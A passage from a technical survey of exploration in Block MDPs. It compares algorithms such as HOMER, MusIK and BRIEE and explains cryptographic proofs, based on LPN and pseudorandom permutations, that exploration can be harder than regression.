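|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, left | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen, right | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Study, left | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Study, right | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

All images of the garden have the same column, and no two rooms share a column, so the predictor has to put the three rooms into different groups.

Two rooms can have identical columns if they always occur in the same proportion. For example, if a door leads to a bright cellar 80% of the time and a dark one 20% of the time, whatever the robot did before, HOMER might merge the two cellars. This does no harm, because any policy that maximizes the chance of reaching one also maximizes the chance of reaching the other. Misra and colleagues call images from such rooms backward kinematically inseparable.

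### Predicting actions instead

An older idea is to group images by predicting the robot's last action from the images before and after it. Misra and colleagues show that this can merge rooms that a learner must keep apart. In the building, the robot can reach the garden or the balcony only by going left, so a predictor can put them in the same group and still be perfect. A policy that always goes to the garden then reaches the group in every episode, so the cover may contain no policy that reaches the balcony.

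Mhammedi and colleagues solved this problem by also predicting earlier actions. To build the cover for step h, their algorithm, MusIK (Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics), works backwards from step t = h − 1 to step 1. At each t, it already has a set of partial policies for the steps from t + 1 to h − 1. It then does the following:

1. Play a random policy from the cover for step t, take a random action a, and follow a randomly chosen partial policy j until step h.
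2. Train a predictor of the pair (a, j) from the images at steps t and h. The predictor chooses a decoder from Φ and uses only the decoded groups.
3. For each group at step h, define a new partial policy. It looks at the image at step t, finds the pair (a, j) that most probably led to the group, takes action a and then follows j.

Since all pairs (a, j) are equally likely, the probability of a pair given the two images is proportional to the probability that the pair leads from the first room to the second. The most likely pair is therefore the one that reaches the second room most often.

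In the building, the predictor for t = 2 may still merge the garden and the balcony, which leaves the partial policies "left" and "right". For t = 1, it must predict the first action from an image of the hall and a final image. The robot reaches the garden by first turning left and the balcony by first turning right, so the predictor must now separate them. The resulting policies are "left, then left" and "right, then left". MusIK predicts the partial policy as well as the action because the groups are numbered arbitrarily, so group 1 may be the garden in one round and the cellar in the next.

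### Rooms that are hard to reach

HOMER's guarantee requires that, for each latent state, some policy reaches it with probability at least η, and the number of episodes it needs grows as 1/η³. As with FRANCIS, a single latent state that is almost impossible to reach makes the bound useless, even if that state is irrelevant to the reward. Without the assumption, the policy cover could miss a state, the data for the next step would then lack the states reachable only through it, and the errors might grow with every step.

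MusIK does not need this assumption. Its covers only have to include states that some policy reaches with probability at least ε. In the proof, Mhammedi and colleagues compare the learner with policies that stop whenever they enter a state whose probability of being reached is below a threshold. Stopping in one such state reduces the probability of reaching any later state by at most the threshold, so the total loss is at most S times the threshold.

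MusIK finds a cover after on the order of

$$\frac{A^2H^4S^{10}\left(AS^3+\log|\Phi|\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on ε is the best possible, but the power of S is not. For the building with 2³⁰⁰ decoders and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ episodes, or two million times as many as OLIVE's.

### What the subroutines have to do

Zhang, Song and colleagues use a different kind of oracle in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022). Their algorithm, BRIEE, repeatedly learns a decoder from all its data and then runs value iteration on the decoded states, with count-based bonuses like those of LSVI-UCB. It does not build a policy cover first.

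To learn the decoder, BRIEE looks for features φ(x, a) that can predict the average of any test function g of the next image. Ideally, it would solve

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{g}\ \min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\langle w,\phi(x,a)\rangle-\mathbb{E}\left[g(x')\mid x,a\right]\Big)^2\right].$$

For example, suppose the features merge the kitchen and the study, and g is 1 for images of the garden and 0 for all others. Turning left leads to the garden from the kitchen but not from the study. The best prediction from these features is 1/2 for both rooms, so the squared error is 1/4. BRIEE alternates between finding a test function that the current features predict badly and finding new features that predict all the test functions so far.

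Each transition in the data records only one next image x′, not the average of g over possible next images. Replacing that average with g(x′) adds the variance of g to the error, so the search would favour test functions just because they are noisy. BRIEE therefore subtracts the smallest error that any features in the class achieve for the same g.

This adversarial search has drawbacks. BRIEE needs no minimum probability of reaching a state, but its number of episodes grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Golowich and colleagues also point out that such min-max problems raise theoretical and practical difficulties that plain minimization avoids. Rep-UCB avoids the adversarial search by learning a complete model of the transitions, including how likely each image is, but it needs a class of candidate models that contains the true one, which is a strong assumption for camera images.

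The table compares the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Main subroutine | Every state must be reachable | Episodes as a function of ε and η |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | search for the most optimistic consistent value function | no | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| HOMER | regression on pairs of images, plus policy optimization for one step | yes | $1/\min(\varepsilon^2,\eta^3)$ |
| Rep-UCB | maximum likelihood over models of the images | no | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
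| BRIEE | min-max search over features and test functions | no | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| MusIK | maximum likelihood for actions, given pairs of images | no | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

The subroutines also differ in what they must return. Rohatgi and Foster observe that most of these algorithms need a subroutine that returns an explicit decoder from Φ or the best fit to an arbitrary dataset. Both tasks can be much harder than one-context regression, which accepts any accurate predictor and only has to work on random data that fit the model. For some classes, finding an explicit decoder is NP-hard, but researchers think finding an arbitrary predictor is unlikely to be. Rohatgi and Foster prove that, under a mild condition on Φ, regression on pairs of images with similarly weak requirements is necessary and sufficient for exploration.

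### Combination locks with noisy observations

The experiments with HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK all use a lock with ten actions and three latent states per step, two good and one bad. Each good state has its own correct action, which leads to one of the two good states at the next step with equal probability. Any other action leads to the bad state, which the learner cannot leave. Taking the correct final action in a good state gives a reward of 1. Entering the bad state gives a reward of 0.1 (in some versions, only half of the time), so a short-sighted learner prefers to go there.

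The learner sees a noisy vector that contains the state and the step number, scrambled by a fixed matrix. For a horizon of 100, the vector has 128 entries. Because of the noise, two states can occasionally produce the same vector, so the lock is not strictly a Block MDP.

Random play opens a 100-step lock with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The two good states have different correct actions at about 90 of the 100 steps, so a fixed sequence of actions succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻⁹⁰, and a successful policy has to recognize the state.

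Misra and colleagues gave each algorithm up to 10 million episodes to earn half the optimal reward. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, failed for horizons above 3 because they learned to collect the small rewards instead. With a bonus for unfamiliar observations, they succeeded up to a horizon of 25 but not at 50 or 100. HOMER succeeded at every horizon up to 100, using 10,000 real transitions to train the predictor for each step. Over the 100 steps, it wrongly merged two states only once. At step 8, it merged the two good states, which was correct because they happened to have the same correct action.

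In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, both HOMER and BRIEE solved locks with up to 100 steps, and BRIEE always needed fewer episodes. Mhammedi and colleagues tested MusIK with 60,000 to 75,000 episodes for 25 steps, 250,000 to 450,000 for 50 steps, and 1 to 1.3 million for 100 steps. At 100 steps, HOMER and BRIEE needed almost three times as many episodes as MusIK. The comparison is indirect because Mhammedi and colleagues took the older algorithms' results from the BRIEE paper, where a lock counts as solved once three of five runs succeed. This criterion favours the older algorithms.

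These numbers are far below the theoretical guarantees. For 100 steps and ten actions, MusIK's bound is above 10¹⁷ episodes, even if S counts only the three states at a single step. Part of the difference arises because HOMER and MusIK trained only the last action at each step and attached it to a policy they already had. This shortcut works in the lock because the best way to reach a good state extends the best way to reach an earlier one. In general it can fail, because the best route to a state may start differently from the best routes to the states before it.

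With this shortcut, MusIK predicts only the most recent action, like the older method that can confuse the garden with the balcony. This weakness does not affect learning in the lock, because the two good states always occur in equal proportion and the learner can safely merge them when it builds the cover. The experiments therefore do not test the prediction of earlier actions, which MusIK's guarantee for general Block MDPs relies on.

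## A cryptographic proof that exploration can cost more than prediction

The computational-statistical gap that Block MDPs inherit from one-context regression comes entirely from the difficulty of prediction. One objection is that prediction often works well in practice, for example when neural networks transcribe speech or predict how proteins fold, so this lower bound gives little information about the difficulty of reinforcement learning itself.

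Golowich and colleagues reply to this objection with a different kind of theorem, called a separation. They construct Block MDPs in which regression on data from the environment is not easy and exploration takes even more computation, provided that a strong version of the LPN assumption holds.

### Where prediction is enough

A fast regression algorithm is enough for learning in some settings, including single-step episodes and learning from a dataset that already covers every latent state. With such a dataset, a method called fitted Q-iteration solves one regression problem per step.

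Regression is also enough if transitions are deterministic, because the learner can make its own labels. In the building with six rooms, the robot can turn left or right at random in the hall and label the next image with the direction it took. Left always leads to the kitchen and right to the study, so a predictor of this label can tell the two rooms apart. At the next step, the robot can compare whole action sequences in the same way. No predictor can distinguish images that follow "left, right" from images that follow "right, left", because both sequences lead to the cellar, so the robot drops one. It never has to keep more sequences than there are rooms.

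Proving that exploration can be computationally harder than prediction therefore requires environments where actions chosen without using observations provide no labels. Golowich and colleagues use latent MDPs in which every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over latent states. A policy can change this distribution only by reacting to what it observes.

The observations must also be hard to decode, but not so hard that regression becomes intractable, as it would with a standard encryption scheme. Public-key encryption has the further problem that anyone can encrypt. A learner could generate its own labeled observations of any latent state and run the regression algorithm on them to get a decoder, which would make exploration easy. LPN avoids both problems because some algorithms for it beat exhaustive search, and because it is possible to change the bit that a noisy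 parity hides without knowing that bit.

### A two-step environment

The simplest example has two steps and two latent states, 0 and 1. The first state is a random bit b. The learner plays a bit a, and the second state is b + a, where all sums of bits are modulo 2. Any fixed action leads to state 0 half the time.

The environment also has a secret string s of n bits. In latent state b, the learner observes a random string u of n bits together with the bit

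$$y = \langle u, s\rangle + e + b \pmod 2.$$

Here ⟨u, s⟩ is the parity of the secret bits that u selects, and the error e is 1 with probability 1/2 − δ. For δ = 0.1, the error flips the answer 40% of the time. For example, if s = 101 and u = 110, the parity is 1, so with b = 1 and no error, y is 0.

The construction so far is not a Block MDP, because the same pair (u, y) can come from either state. Each observation therefore also contains an encryption of b, made of many more noisy parities with b added to each. Their error probability is 1/2 − 2δ², or 0.48. Someone who knows s can compute the noiseless parities and subtract them, which leaves many noisy copies of b, each correct 52% of the time. With 20,000 copies, a majority vote is wrong less than once in a million observations. The environment never emits the observations for which the vote would fail, so decoding is exact.

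### With a label

In a regression problem, each observation comes with a label c whose distribution depends only on the latent bit. Suppose that c equals b with probability 1/2 + ε, and that ε = 0.25. Adding the label to y gives

$$y + c = \langle u, s\rangle + e + (b + c).$$

The term b + c is 0 with probability 0.75, and e is 0 with probability 0.6. Their sum is 0 with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, so (u, y + c) is an ordinary LPN equation with noise 0.45. In general, the noise is 1/2 − 2δε.

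The regression algorithm passes these equations to an LPN solver, which returns the secret. The algorithm then uses the secret to decode the observations and averages the labels for each latent state. This fails if the labels hardly depend on the latent state, but in that case a constant prediction is accurate enough. The algorithm cannot always determine which case applies, so it computes both predictors and keeps the one with the smaller error on fresh data.

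### Without a label

A learner that explores without rewards has no labels. A single bit y is useless on its own, because b is a fair coin and so y is a fair coin whatever the secret is. But the two observations of an episode depend on the same b:

$$y_1 = \langle u_1, s\rangle + e_1 + b, \qquad y_2 = \langle u_2, s\rangle + e_2 + b + a.$$

The learner knows a, so it can cancel b by adding everything up:

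$$y_1 + y_2 + a = \langle u_1 + u_2,\, s\rangle + e_1 + e_2.$$

This is also an LPN equation, but it contains two environment errors instead of one environment error and a fairly reliable label. It is correct with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so its noise rate is 0.48, or 1/2 − 2δ² in general. The rows of the encryption give even noisier equations.

The difference grows as δ shrinks. The table shows the noise for ε = 0.25.

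| δ | Noise with a label, 1/2 − 2δε | Noise from a pair of observations, 1/2 − 2δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.4998 |
| 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.499998 |

### Why slightly more noise can take much more time

If the noise rate is 1/2 − γ, a learner with unlimited computing power needs a number of equations proportional to 1/γ². Reducing γ from 0.05 to 0.02 multiplies this number by 6.25.

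The fast algorithms suffer much more. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) summarizes the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, which looks for groups of equations whose left-hand sides add up to a single unknown. The method divides the unknowns into blocks. Two equations with the same coefficients in the first block add up to an equation without that block. With 100 unknowns in four blocks, three rounds of adding leave equations in only 25 unknowns, few enough for a search. But each of these equations is a sum of eight original ones, and it is correct with probability

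$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2\gamma)^8.$$

The number of such sums needed to recognize the right answer grows with the inverse square of this advantage, so reducing γ from 0.05 to 0.02 multiplies that number by about 2.3 million. With more blocks, the algorithm needs fewer equations that match on a block, but the penalty for noise increases.

A separation requires the running time of LPN to grow faster than any polynomial in 1/γ. Otherwise, replacing δ by δ² would increase the running time by only a polynomial factor. For many statistical problems the running time grows polynomially, so Golowich and colleagues have to assume that LPN's grows faster.

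### Simulating an episode

Adding the two observations is one way to use an episode, but a cleverer algorithm might find a better one. To rule this out, Golowich and colleagues show that LPN equations with noise 0.48 are enough to simulate the environment. Leaving out the encryption, the simulation works as follows:

1. Take an equation (u, y) with noise 0.48, and draw a random string u₁ and a random bit y₁.
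2. Show the learner (u₁, y₁) as the first observation.
3. When the learner plays a, show it (u₁ + u, y₁ + y + a) as the second observation.

In the real environment, y₁ differs from the parity ⟨u₁, s⟩ by z₁ = e₁ + b, which is a fair coin flip. Before the learner's action is added, the second answer differs from its parity by z₂ = e₂ + b, which agrees with z₁ 52% of the time. The simulated pair has exactly the same distribution. The simulator can add the learner's action to b without access to b.

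The simulator must also produce encryptions of b. It takes fresh equations with noise 0.48 and adds the same bit to all their answers, and this bit must have the right probability given z₁ and z₂. By Bayes' rule, b is 1 with probability 9/13 if z₁ and z₂ are both 1, with probability 4/13 if both are 0, and with probability 1/2 if they differ. The simulator cannot compute z₁ and z₂, because they depend on the secret. But it can add z₁ to the error of a fresh equation (u′, y′) with error e′ by adding the whole first pair:

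$$y' + y_1 = \langle u' + u_1,\, s\rangle + e' + z_1.$$

The simulator adds the first pair to every fresh equation with probability 5/26, about 19%, and adds the second pair, as it was before the action, with the same probability. Otherwise it tosses a coin and adds the result to every answer. If z₁ and z₂ are both 1, the hidden bit is 1 with probability 1/2 + 5/26 = 9/13, and its probability is also correct in the other cases. For the second observation, the simulator also adds a to these answers.

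### Turning a policy into labels

A policy that always played a = b would reach state 0 in every episode. Suppose an exploration algorithm returns a policy cover from which a randomly drawn policy reaches each state with probability within 1/4 of the highest possible. Then such a policy reaches state 0 at least 75% of the time.

Golowich and colleagues label each observation according to the policy that produced it. For instance, we can simulate half of the episodes with the learned policy and label their second observations 0. In the other half, we always play the opposite of the learned policy's action and label the second observations 1. The label then equals the latent state at least 75% of the time. Adding the label to y gives LPN equations with noise at most 0.45, and we can use a solver for that noise level to find the secret.

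Because the simulation used only equations with noise 0.48, a fast exploration algorithm and a fast solver for noise 0.45 together give a fast solver for noise 0.48. If exploration were as easy as regression, equations at the two noise levels would be about equally hard to solve.

### Longer episodes

The two-step example requires a policy cover that reaches each state with nearly the highest possible probability. This is stronger than the usual definition, which only requires a certain fraction of that probability. In two steps, random play meets the usual definition without any learning, since it reaches each of the two states half the time.

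The full proof uses a longer latent MDP, called a counter. The latent state at step h consists of a new random bit and the number of earlier bits that the learner has guessed correctly. The learner's action is its guess of the current bit. With 20 bits, random guessing or any fixed sequence of actions gets every bit right in about one in a million episodes. A learner that can decode its observations guesses every bit correctly.

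An observation must reveal the number of correct guesses and the current bit, but not which guesses were correct. At step h, it contains h bits, each encrypted separately as a noisy parity. The last is the current bit. The others, in random order, are 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one.

This complicates regression. Suppose that after two random guesses the label is 1 if exactly one of them was correct. Given the guesses, the label is uncorrelated with each hidden bit but determines their sum modulo 2. To cancel that sum, the regression algorithm must add two noisy parities. If their errors are independent, the result again has noise 0.48, no better than an exploring learner gets.

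Golowich and colleagues solve this by making the errors within an observation dependent. With probability 2δ, all of them are 0, and otherwise each is an independent fair coin flip. For δ = 0.1, the sum of any number of these errors is 0 with probability 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6, the same as for a single error. They also prove that any label far from constant correlates with the sum of some of the hidden bits, so regression always yields the less noisy equations. An exploring learner cannot use this dependence, because the parities within an observation hide different random bits. To cancel a bit, the learner has to combine observations from different steps, whose errors are independent.

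### Batches of equations with dependent errors

Simulating a counter with three steps takes six noisy parities, not counting the encryptions, because the bit from step 1 affects all three observations, the bit from step 2 affects two, and the bit from step 3 affects one. In general, H steps take H(H + 1)/2 parities, and their errors depend on one another through the hidden bits. *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies this problem separately under the name batch LPN. The learner receives batches of k equations whose left-hand sides are independent and random, but the k errors in a batch come from a joint distribution.

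Some joint distributions make the problem easy. If exactly one of the three answers in each batch is wrong, the sum of the three answers is always off by 1. Correcting the sum gives a noiseless equation, and Gaussian elimination on these equations finds the secret.

Arora and Ge found a more general method, called linearization, which the following example illustrates. Suppose at most one of three answers is wrong. No sum of answers is reliable now, but the product of the first two errors is always 0:

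$$\big(y_1 + \langle u_1, s\rangle\big)\big(y_2 + \langle u_2, s\rangle\big) = 0.$$

This equation is exact but quadratic in the secret bits. Treating each product of two secret bits as a new unknown makes it linear. A 100-bit secret gives 5,050 unknowns, and a few thousand batches are enough to solve for them. Arora and Ge proved that this linearization takes time $n^{O(k)}$ if there is some pattern by which two possible error vectors never differ. Here, two possible error vectors never differ in all three positions.

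Golowich and colleagues show that batch LPN is hard when the errors in a batch come from a δ-Santha-Vazirani source. This means that each bit, given any values of the earlier ones, is 1 with probability between 1/2 − δ and 1/2 + δ. Every error pattern is possible under such a source, so the method of Arora and Ge does not apply. In the two-step example, z₁ is a fair coin and z₂ agrees with it 52% of the time, so the pair is a 0.02-source. But if exactly one of three answers is always wrong, the first two errors determine the third.

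The theorem gives a way to convert ordinary LPN equations with noise $1/2 - 2^{k+2}\delta$ into a batch whose errors follow any given δ-Santha-Vazirani source, as long as δ is below $1/2^{k+3}$. The conversion takes time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. For batches of constant size, batch LPN with such errors is therefore as hard as ordinary LPN at a slightly lower noise level.

The conversion builds the batch one equation at a time and adds a random selection of the earlier equations to each new one, as in the simulation of the encryption. The new error then depends on the earlier errors in the required way, even though nobody knows what those errors are. Adding independent noise to the equations would not be enough. To produce z₁ and z₂ that way, the sum of the two original errors would have to be at least as far from a fair coin as z₁ + z₂ is. That requires original equations with noise 0.4, but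 the proof can only use equations with noise close to 0.48.

In the counter, each error, conditioned on all the others, is within $2^{2H+4}\delta^2$ of a fair coin, and it is important that this bound scales with $\delta^2$ rather than $\delta$. The encryptions contain far too many rows for the batch theorem, whose overhead is exponential in the batch size, so the simulator uses the theorem to choose only the $H$ hidden bits and adds them to independent equations.

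### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns reward-free exploration. Let L be the horizon times the number of actions times the number of latent states, and let K be a bound on the overall size of the problem, including the length of an observation and log |Φ|. Under the LPN assumption described below, there is, for every constant C, a family of Block MDPs with two properties:

- A regression algorithm predicts labels with mean squared error at most 1/Lᶜ, using some number m of samples and some time T.
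- No algorithm that uses at most Kᶜ·m episodes and Kᶜ·T time finds a policy cover that reaches every state at least 1/Lᶜ times as often as possible, allowing for an additive loss of 1/4.

The theorem also applies only to algorithms of limited length that output programs of limited length, a restriction Golowich and colleagues regard as a technicality. They define coverage as an average over the policies in the cover, so a huge set with only one good policy does not count as good coverage.

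The second property leaves open whether exploration needs more time or more episodes. But with unlimited computing power, polynomially many episodes are enough to find a cover, so the difficulty is computational. The condition on episodes comes from a detail of the proof. The labels from a learned policy have an unknown error rate, and guessing that rate multiplies the running time by about the number of samples. Golowich and colleagues therefore use an LPN algorithm by Lyubashevsky that needs few samples, and they must keep the number of samples small throughout the argument.

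### The assumption about very noisy equations

The assumption is that no algorithm can find an n-bit secret in time polynomial in $1/\delta$ from equations with noise rate $1/2 - \delta$, where $\delta = 2^{-n/\log\log n}$. This must hold even if the algorithm receives an advice string of polynomial length for each n.

The amount of data needed does not rule out such an algorithm, since about n/δ² equations determine the secret. The best known running time at this noise level is $2^{O(n/\log\log\log n)}$, which is larger than any power of 1/δ. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman listed better noise tolerance as an open problem.

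Golowich and colleagues derive the theorem from this assumption by applying the reduction many times. Suppose exploration were never more than a polynomial factor harder than regression. Then a solver for noise 1/2 − δ would give a solver for noise of about 1/2 − δ², with a running time larger by a factor polynomial in n and 1/δ. Starting from δ = 2⁻¹⁰, seven rounds reduce δ to 2⁻²⁰, 2⁻⁴⁰ and so on down to 2⁻¹²⁸⁰. The rounds multiply the running time by powers of 2¹⁰, 2²⁰, …, 2⁶⁴⁰. The product of these numbers is 2¹²⁷⁰, so the total increase is only a power of the final 1/δ. About log n rounds would produce an algorithm that the assumption rules out. Because the number of rounds grows with n, there is a different algorithm for each n, so the assumption has to cover algorithms with advice.

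The evidence for this assumption is weaker than the evidence that LPN is hard in general. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that researchers widely expect LPN to be hard even when the noise rate is as small as about $1/\sqrt n$, where the best algorithms are far from polynomial. That expectation is about whether LPN can be solved in time polynomial in n at low noise, while this assumption is about how fast the running time grows as the noise rate approaches 1/2. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute the assumption, because it does not depend on rETH.

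### Limits of the separation

The theorem does not cover learning with a reward. The proof loses factors that are exponential in H², so the horizon has to be tiny compared with the length of the secret. Golowich and colleagues set $H = (\log n)^{1/3}$. With base-2 logarithms, a secret of 134 million bits gives a horizon of 3, and a secret of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits gives only 10. If the counter gave a reward for guessing everything right, random play would earn it at least about once in a thousand episodes, and regression could recover the secret by using the reward as a label. Golowich and colleagues prove a separate, exponential lower bound for learners that have a reward and explore by calling a regression solver.

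The regression problem in the theorem is also easier than one-context regression over the whole decoder class Φ. The observations must come from the distribution that some mixture of latent states produces at one step of an environment in the family, and the labels must depend only on the latent state. Golowich and colleagues call such data realizable and consider the restriction fair, because a learner would naturally collect data of this kind. Without it, someone could supply observations with valid encryptions but replace the less noisy parity with random bits, which would remove the information their regression algorithm relies on. The theorem therefore compares exploration with regression on realizable data for a family of environments. It leaves open whether there is a decoder class for which exploration is harder than regression on arbitrary observations.

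The gap is polynomial, so although C can be as large as we like, the theorem does not show that exploration is exponentially harder than regression. Regression is also very slow in these environments, because it requires solving LPN. For example, if K is 2¹⁰ and regression takes 2²⁰⁰ steps, a gap of degree 3 means that exploration takes more than 2²³⁰ steps. The theorem does not rule out an exploration algorithm whose running time is the square of the regression algorithm's.

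The separation also appears only at extreme noise levels. For a horizon of 3, the bounds in the proof lose a factor of about 2¹²⁹ for regression and 2¹⁸ for exploration. If δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and we ignore the accuracy ε, regression corresponds to equations that are right with an advantage of about 2⁻¹¹²⁹ over a coin toss, and exploration to equations with an advantage of about 2⁻¹⁹⁸². With δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bounds would give no gap. The theorem concerns what is possible as problems grow, and it gives no estimate for environments of practical size.

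### A later separation with fast regression

Golowich and colleagues suggest that the strongest possible result would show that exploration can be cryptographically hard even when regression takes polynomial time. They note that this is difficult to prove because few rich decoder classes are known to have fast regression algorithms.

In 2025, Rohatgi and Foster proved a similar result for a larger class of environments, Generalized Block MDPs. In an ordinary Block MDP, the images of a room have the same distribution however the robot got there. In a Generalized Block MDP, the distribution can also depend on which door the robot came through. Rohatgi and Foster construct a decoder class for which one-context regression takes polynomial time, but reward-free exploration is hard even if the learner can return to earlier observations. They assume the hardness of continuous learning with errors,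 a relative of LPN that uses real numbers instead of bits.

The construction is a version of the combination lock and builds on Tiegel's hardness result for learning halfspaces from noisy labels. These environments may have no cover that reaches every state as often as possible. But a weaker cover always exists, and polynomially many samples are enough to find one, so the hardness is again purely computational.

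This removes the polynomial limit on the gap, but only by allowing the images of a room to depend on how the learner reached it. For ordinary Block MDPs, no later result seems to show that exploration can be hard when regression is fast.

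## Why access to a regression solver is not enough

In the LPN environments, regression is slow and exploration is slower still. Golowich and colleagues' second theorem shows that exploration can take exponential time even if regression takes no computation. The theorem covers learners that pursue a reward.

The learner can play episodes and call a regression oracle. In each call, it supplies a policy, a step h and a labelling program that assigns an episode a label of 0 or 1 based on all its observations, actions and rewards. The oracle returns a predictor that estimates the average label from the observation at step h, with a mean squared error of at most ε. For example, a robot could submit a policy that turns left or right at random and a program that outputs 1 if the first turn was left. The predictor then estimates the probability that the first turn was left from a later image.

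The theorem assumes that pseudorandom permutations, a kind of cipher, exist with sub-exponential security. Under this assumption, there is a constant c > 0 and a family of Block MDPs with two actions, horizon H and about 3H latent states for which a learner needs either an oracle with $\varepsilon \le 2^{-H^c}$ or a running time of at least $2^{H^c}$ to come within 1/2 of the optimal reward with probability at least 1/2. With unlimited computing power, polynomially many episodes are enough.

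### A lock with a new code in every episode

Suppose a combination lock draws a new random code for each episode. A display shows, in encrypted form, which button to press next, 0 or 1. A wrong press jams the lock, and for the rest of the episode the display shows encrypted images that mean "jammed". The reward is 1 if the lock has not jammed by step H. The latent state at each step is 0, 1 or jammed.

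A learner that can read the display always earns the reward. With a horizon of 30, a learner that presses at random earns it only by getting 29 presses in a row right, which happens about once in 537 million episodes.

Because the code is random, every fixed sequence of presses does equally badly. After one press of any button, the lock has jammed with probability 1/2, and the display shows 0 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. After two presses, these probabilities are 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. At every step, all fixed action sequences lead to the same distribution over latent states, a property Golowich and colleagues call open-loop indistinguishability. An open-loop policy ignores its observations.

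### Labels that carry no information

A learner can use its own actions as labels, as the robot in the building does. This works in the original lock even if images replace the green and red light. The combination is fixed, so the first press determines whether the next image means green or red.

In the new lock, both buttons are equally likely to jam it. The label is a fair coin flip in each of the three latent states, so the best predictor is the constant 1/2. The learner could have computed this constant without the solver by averaging the labels.

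More elaborate labels don't help, because the encryption makes the pixels look unrelated to the latent state. Suppose the learner presses 0 whenever the top left pixel is black. Black pixels look no more common in images that mean 0 than in other images, so this policy jams the lock about as often as random presses would, and its presses aren't useful labels. The learner has to decode the images to do better than chance, but it can only learn to decode them from labels produced by a policy that already does better than chance. Rewards don't help either, because they are almost always 0.

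Small chance correlations remain between images and latent states. Each latent state in the construction has 2ᴴ images. For H = 30, the frequency of a typical image property, such as the color of one pixel, differs between two states by only about 0.00003. A constant predictor then has an excess squared error of about 10⁻⁹, so an oracle with a larger tolerance can return it. A more accurate oracle would have to return some information about the latent state, which is why the theorem has to allow for exponentially small ε.

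### Pseudorandom permutations

Golowich and colleagues first study a lock that assigns images to latent states at random. Each image is a string of 5H bits, and each latent state has 2ᴴ random strings. They prove, without any hardness assumption, that a learner needs either an error tolerance of about $2^{-H/8}$ or about $2^{H/8}$ episodes and oracle calls. But this lock also requires a huge amount of data, because its decoder has no short description. For H = 30, the decoder is a list of almost 100 billion strings.

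A pseudorandom permutation replaces this list with a short key. It is a family of functions $F_\rho$ on ℓ-bit strings, one for each ℓ-bit key ρ, with three properties:

1. Each $F_\rho$ maps the ℓ-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves.
2. Anyone who knows ρ can quickly compute $F_\rho$ and its inverse.
3. A program that can request values of a function, but does not know ρ, cannot tell whether the function is $F_\rho$ for a random key or a completely random function. If it runs for at most t(ℓ) steps, its probability of answering "1" differs between the two cases by at most 1/q(ℓ).

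Sub-exponential security means that t(ℓ) and q(ℓ) are both $2^{\ell^c}$ for some constant c > 0. Permutations with this security exist if there are sub-exponentially secure one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, so the assumption doesn't depend on any particular cipher. If the permutations are secure only against polynomial-time programs, the theorem still gives a super-polynomial bound.

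The encrypted lock displays a latent state s by drawing a random number i between 1 and 2ᴴ and showing $F_\rho(s,i)$. Anyone with the key can recover s from this image. For H = 30, the key has 150 bits, so there are 2¹⁵⁰ candidate decoders. The amount of data OLIVE needs grows only with the logarithm of this number, so polynomially many episodes are enough.

### Replacing the oracle with a constant

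Suppose a fast learner could open every encrypted lock with the help of an oracle. We could then try to use it to distinguish $F_\rho$ from a random function. Given an unknown function J, we proceed as follows:

1. Simulate the lock. We choose the code ourselves and produce the images by applying J to pairs (s, i).
2. Whenever the learner calls the oracle, play simulated episodes with the policy it supplies, average the labels, and return this average as a constant predictor.
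3. When the learner stops, check whether all the constants were accurate enough and how often its final policy opens the lock. We can do this because we know the latent states.

If J is random, then with probability at least 2/3 all the constants are accurate and the final policy opens the lock less than 3/8 of the time. If J is $F_\rho$, the same must happen almost as often, because otherwise we would have broken the cipher. When it does, the constants are valid answers from an oracle with tolerance ε, yet the learner fails. For at least one key, this happens more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption that the learner can open every encrypted lock.

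The proof relies on the oracle being free to return any predictor within its tolerance, even different predictors for identical calls. Golowich and colleagues think a natural learning algorithm is unlikely to need identical answers to identical calls.

### Why this is not a separation

Regression is also intractable in the encrypted lock. Anyone who can request values of $F_\rho$ can produce images of two latent states and label each one with its state. A fast regression algorithm could learn from these examples to tell which state a new image shows. This would be impossible if $F_\rho$ were a random function, so the algorithm could be used to distinguish $F_\rho$ from a random function, which would break the cipher.

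The LPN theorem compares the time exploration takes with the time regression takes. In the setting of this section's theorem, neither is fast, and exploration stays hard even with access to a regression solver. The bound is exponential, whereas the LPN gap is polynomial, and the cryptographic assumption is more standard. But this section's theorem gives no example of an environment where a neural network could predict well and exploration would still be slow. It rules out algorithms that work efficiently in every Block MDP and use regression as their only subroutine.

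### Three cases where regression is enough

If an episode has only one step, the rewards are the labels, and the learner takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't have to explore, because its actions don't affect which observations it sees. The prediction for the best action may be too low and the prediction for the chosen action too high, so the learner loses at most twice the largest prediction error. With A actions, the average loss is at most $2A\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 0.02 for ten actions and ε = 10⁻⁶.

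**Data that cover every policy.** With longer episodes, regression is enough if the learner already has data from all the relevant latent states. The condition is that no policy visits any latent state more than κ times as often as the data do. Fitted Q-iteration then works backwards from the last step. For each action, it labels an observation with the reward plus the highest predicted value at the next observation, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a Block MDP, the average of this label depends only on the latent state and the action, even if the predictions for the next step are wrong, so the oracle can always predict it. The final policy loses at most

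$$2H^3\sqrt{\kappa A\varepsilon}.$$

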